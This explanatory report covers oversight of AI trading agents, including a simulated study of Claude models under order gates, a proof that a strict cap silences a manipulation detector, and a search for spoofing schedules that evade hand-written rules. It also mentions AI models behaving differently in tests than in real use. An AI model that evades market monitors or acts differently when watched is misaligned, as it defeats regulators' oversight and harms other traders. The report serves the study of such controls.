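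### How Europe tests and identifies algorithms

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it and must watch its own orders for signs of manipulation. It must also have a kill switch to immediately cancel all its unfilled orders.

Each firm normally tests its own software, so these tests are poorly suited to finding coordination between rivals.

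European firms also have to identify any algorithm behind each trade they report. One field identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm that executed it. The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier and use it consistently. A regulator can therefore see that one program made 10,000 of a firm's trades. The American Consolidated Audit Trail does not record which program made a trade.

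Each firm invents its own identifiers, so two firms that rent the same language model will report unrelated codes. A reinforcement-learning agent's strategy can also change every day while its identifier stays the same. To be useful for studying coordination, an identifier would also have to show the underlying model and its version.

### Two Claude models behind a gate

The TradeGauntlet study from November 2026 tested how gates affect language-model agents. It ran 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model did the buying task in half its sessions and acted as a market maker in the other half.

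The researchers compared two gates with no gate. The per-order gate rejected any limit order larger than twice the usual quantity at the best prices. It also rejected orders that would trade with the model's own waiting orders or leave it quoting at more than two prices on one side. The aggregate gate added a cap of twice the usual quantity on the total of the model's waiting orders on one side.

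Every alert was for a self-match by a market maker. The table shows Sonnet's results as a market maker. It measures trading by two-sided fills, which are the smaller of the number of lots bought and the number sold.

| Sonnet as a market maker | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Task only, no gate | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only, aggregate gate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
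| Conduct reminder, no gate | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Conduct reminder, aggregate gate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Across both prompts, the gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 3.2 lots, or 15%. Little of that reduction came from blocking self-matches. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 were for quoting at too many prices, 16 for self-matches and 9 for exceeding the aggregate cap. Blocking only self-matches, an option some exchanges offer, would probably have removed the same alerts while reducing fills less.

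The one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced the share of Sonnet's sessions with alerts by 11 percentage points without detectably reducing its trading. With Haiku, it reduced two-sided fills by about a fifth and had no detectable benefit, because Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. A broker could not assume that an instruction that worked on one model would work on another.

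The aggregate cap also hindered ordinary buying. Haiku typically completed about 60% of its 40-lot order, and the cap lowered that share by about five percentage points.

### Why a strict gate guarantees zero alerts

If a control blocks self-matches, a detector that looks for them will find nothing. Nandi and colleagues proved that a cap on waiting orders can disable a detector in the same way.

Let d be the usual quantity at the best prices when an order arrives, leaving out the trader's own orders. The gate and the detector use it as follows:

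gate: reject the order if the trader's waiting quantity on that side would exceed m × d

detector: raise an alert if a group of the trader's orders still has at least k × (the group's largest d) waiting when the trader trades on the other side

If m is smaller than k, the detector can never raise an alert about orders that passed the gate. The proof looks at the last order in the group to arrive:

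1. When the gate accepted that order, the trader's whole waiting quantity on that side was at most m × d.
2. That d cannot be larger than the group's largest d, so the group's quantity was at most m × (the group's largest d).
3. From then on, trades and cancellations could only reduce the group's quantity.
4. The quantity is therefore still below k × (the group's largest d) when the trader trades on the other side, and the detector stays silent.

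In the study, m was 2 and k was 3. If the usual quantity is 400 shares, the gate lets at most 800 wait, and the detector reacts only at 1,200.

The researchers demonstrated this by running the same trading script under each setup. The detector flagged all 40 sessions with no gate and all 40 with the per-order gate, but none with the aggregate gate. If a broker reports zero alerts to a regulator, that might therefore reflect only how the broker set its gate.

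A broker that runs its detector on rejected orders as well as accepted ones can see that an agent keeps trying to trade with itself, even if its pre-trade checks block the orders. This evidence matters if the customer later moves the agent to a broker with looser checks, which might let those trades through.

### Searching for manipulation the rules would miss

The Claude models had legitimate tasks, so their sessions provide little evidence about deliberate manipulation. The researchers also asked Sonnet to design manipulative order schedules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. That result covers only one model and one prompt, and people can manipulate markets without a language model's help.

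The researchers instead used a simple search program to find schedules. It tried many variations and kept those that profited most from moving the price, with a heavy penalty for setting off alerts from the hand-written rules. They ran 24 searches and tested each winning schedule in 100 new sessions, then did the same with honest trading scripts.

| Detector | Manipulative sessions flagged | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other honest sessions flagged |
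|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

The order-to-trade ratio here is the number of orders and cancellations divided by the number of fills. With this ratio added, the learned detector caught nothing extra, and its false alerts on the large market maker rose from 15 to 23.

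The hand-written rules had a detection rate of zero because the search had selected schedules that avoided them. The same rules flagged 64 of 100 schedules drawn at random. When Nandi and colleagues replayed some of the winning schedules on real Nasdaq price movements with no gate, between 16 and 23 of 30 sessions set off an alert. After a new search on those prices, only three or four did. Fixed rules offer limited protection against a manipulator who can study them, but they may still catch one who has practised only in a calm simulator.

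The learned detector's perfect score also overstates how well it works. Its training examples came from the same family of schedules as the test, and it relied mostly on one trait that all of those schedules shared and the honest scripts lacked. However, a further search for a schedule that evaded all three detectors at once found none.

### What a cap prevents and what it costs

A cap on displayed quantity is meant to make spoofing less profitable even when it goes undetected. To measure this effect, the researchers compared each schedule's results in a market that reacted to waiting orders with its results in one that did not.

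In a comparison of the best schedules from several searches, a cap at twice the usual quantity reduced this gain by an estimated 37% to 44%, and a cap equal to the usual quantity reduced it by an estimated 59% to 67%. When only orders near the best price could affect the market, the looser cap reduced the gain by 0% to 24%.

That second version is probably more realistic. In the separate ABIDES simulation, waiting orders of six times the usual quantity moved the price no more than orders of the usual quantity, so a cap at twice the usual quantity would leave most of their effect on the price in place.

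Tightening the cap hurts honest traders. The stricter cap shut the large market maker out almost entirely, and a program executing a customer's order completed about 20 percentage points less of the order. The looser cap barely affected that program. A patient market maker lost 31% of its volume under the looser cap, although its profit did not change detectably. A separate limit on frequent cancellations reduced the large market maker's volume by 9%.

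Regulators would find it hard to target the gain from the market's reaction. The manipulative schedules lost money overall in almost every test, and the market's reaction only reduced their losses. Under the price response fitted to Microsoft's shares, the patient market maker gained more from that reaction than any of the searched schedules did, so a large gain is not a sign of manipulation.

The simulator has one product and one account under test, so it cannot show coordination between agents or a scheme split between accounts. Both language models come from Anthropic, each prompt had a single wording, and unreadable model replies left 7% to 8% of sessions incomplete. The same team designed the strategies, the rules and the labels. The study is most useful for comparing controls before using them, and its percentages should not be read as estimates for a real exchange.

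### Hiding orders or trading in batches

An exchange can also hide part of the order book so that fewer traders see a misleading order, a proposal that Nandi and colleagues cite. In their ABIDES results, orders one tick behind the best price moved the midpoint by about a tenth of a half-spread within a second, while orders five ticks behind moved it by about a hundredth in the standard version of the market. This suggests that hiding only the distant prices would achieve little, at least over such a short time. Hiding the nearest prices would do more, but honest traders use them to judge what a purchase will cost.

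Batch trading removes the sequence that spoofing depends on. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a second, without showing them. It then fills as many as it can at a single price. Suppose a batch for the invented stock contains these orders:

| Order | Shares | Limit price |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Buy | 300 | $30.02 |
| Buy | 200 | $30.01 |
| Sell | 200 | $30.00 |
| Sell | 300 | $30.01 |

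All 500 shares trade at $30.01. If someone adds an order to sell 2,000 shares at $30.02, nobody sees it and the price is still $30.01. An order to sell 2,000 at $30.00 could push the price down to $30.00, but some of it would trade, which a spoofer wants to avoid. This protection against spoofing weakens if the exchange publishes a running estimate of the price and lets traders cancel before the batch closes, because a spoofer could then distort the estimate with a large order and cancel it before it trades.

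Neither design would necessarily prevent tacit coordination. Dou and colleagues' speculators learned to trade less aggressively in a kind of batch market, with one price for all the orders in each period. They coordinated through past prices, which an exchange can hardly hide.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, has been warning about trading agents for longer than most officials. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, asked whether firms' growing use of AI could harm financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he said trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* reports that he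 wanted firms to train and test the agents extensively in sandboxes with many agents.

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, the Bank would tend to raise any problem it spotted with the firms involved first.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April 2026. She said the Bank was running simulations and scenario analysis that focused partly on herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

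Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could engage in collusive behaviour, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of them. The committee also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

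These are warnings about what agents could do if their use spread. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

### What a kill switch can stop

Breeden described experiments with the Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, to learn which design features lead agents to herd. The work could also explore whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

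A firm's own kill switch removes one trader. A market-wide switch would be more like a circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a large fall in prices. A switch that stopped only AI agents would help little if those agents were supplying most of the waiting orders. If four of five equally large market makers ran on the same faulty model, switching them off would remove 80% of the group's depth just when other traders wanted to sell. Pausing the whole market would avoid this, but it would also stop everyone else from trading.

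Both switches depend on someone seeing an emergency. Agents that keep a spread at two ticks make the market look calm, so nobody would have a reason to use either switch.

Another possible safeguard is to have a person approve every action, but Breeden thinks this is probably unrealistic. A retail customer who buys shares twice a month can easily approve each purchase, as Robinhood's in-app agents require by default, but nobody could approve every quote change for a market maker that updates its quotes every second.

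### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

American regulators have mostly said that existing rules apply to AI. As Nandi and colleagues note, FINRA's Notice 24-09 explains that this includes generative AI. FINRA's general rule on supervision covers a broker's automated trading as well as its staff. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates EU market regulators, took a similar position in a 2024 statement on AI in services for retail investors, telling firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

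This approach prevents firms from escaping a rule by changing their software, and it spares regulators from having to define an "agent" in a way that will still make sense in two years. The United States considered the alternative in 2015, when the CFTC proposed that some algorithmic traders register with it and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected that their trading secrets could leak. The agency withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted broad principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading.

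Breeden is less confident that neutral rules will be enough. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed.

Whether a rule can be applied to an autonomous agent depends largely on how it defines the offence. FINRA's Rule 5210 describes disruptive quoting as a pattern of orders at several prices, so a regulator can apply it without establishing the agent's intent. The American spoofing ban is just as neutral in its wording, but it requires intent, which a learned strategy may not have.

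Registration would not fix that, but it would tell investigators which firms run which models. It would need to cover something other than the source code the CFTC wanted in 2015, because source code would not reveal a learned strategy, and a language-model agent's behaviour depends on a model that the trading firm may not own. A register of model versions would be more useful for comparing firms and would reveal fewer secrets than source code.

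### Testing rival agents together

Hall's proposal for multi-agent sandboxes addresses the weakness of testing each algorithm alone. A neutral party would have to run the sandboxes, since no trading firm will give a competitor a working copy of its agent.

The length of the test would also matter. Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents needed time to start coordinating with new partners, so agents that would coordinate after a month in the same market could pass a short test. In a long test, agents that practise against their future rivals might learn to coordinate. The host could avoid this by testing copies and deleting them afterwards.

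Even then, a firm can retrain its agent a week later. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. Regulators would still need to watch the live market, for example with regret audits.

### Agents that supervise agents

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time approval and periodic reviews cannot keep up with models that learn continuously. It proposes four layers of oversight, some of which would use AI agents.

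| Layer | Who runs it | What it does |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Self-regulation | The trading firm | Monitors one model and can restrict it within milliseconds |
| Firm-level governance | The trading firm | Combines data from all the firm's models and enforces its limits |
| External regulation | The regulator | Looks for collusion and other risks across firms |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Check the evidence for themselves |

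The paper illustrates the design with a trading agent that learns to spoof. A detector beside the agent would discourage spoofing, as one did in Byrd's experiments. In another simulation the paper cites, a generative model that could spoof was trained with a detector present and eventually learned to avoid detection through honest market making. A firm-level detector would look for schemes split among several of the firm's agents. The regulator's detector would look for schemes split across firms and flag persistent patterns for human investigators.

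Kurshan and colleagues say that this case study shows how the four layers would contain harmful behaviour in real time, but they assembled it from earlier research and did not build or test the layers together. The earlier experiments used simulated markets and detectors trained on known examples of spoofing. Nobody has a comparable set of examples for tacit coordination.

The third layer is still the most relevant to coordination, because it is the only one designed to monitor competing firms together while they trade. The regulator's agents would receive anonymous, aggregated data to protect confidentiality. Those data may be enough to detect that spreads have widened across a market, but an average over a firm's trading could hide the few seconds in which one agent reacted to another. Investigators would then have to return to the audit trail.

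Regulators could also use this layer to send compulsory updates to every firm's controls. That would let them close a gap quickly, but it could create the herding that worries the Bank of England. If an update made every agent stop quoting at the same level of volatility, they would all leave the market together. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and independently designed controls to prevent shared failures, so a regulator would have to avoid sending every firm the same one.
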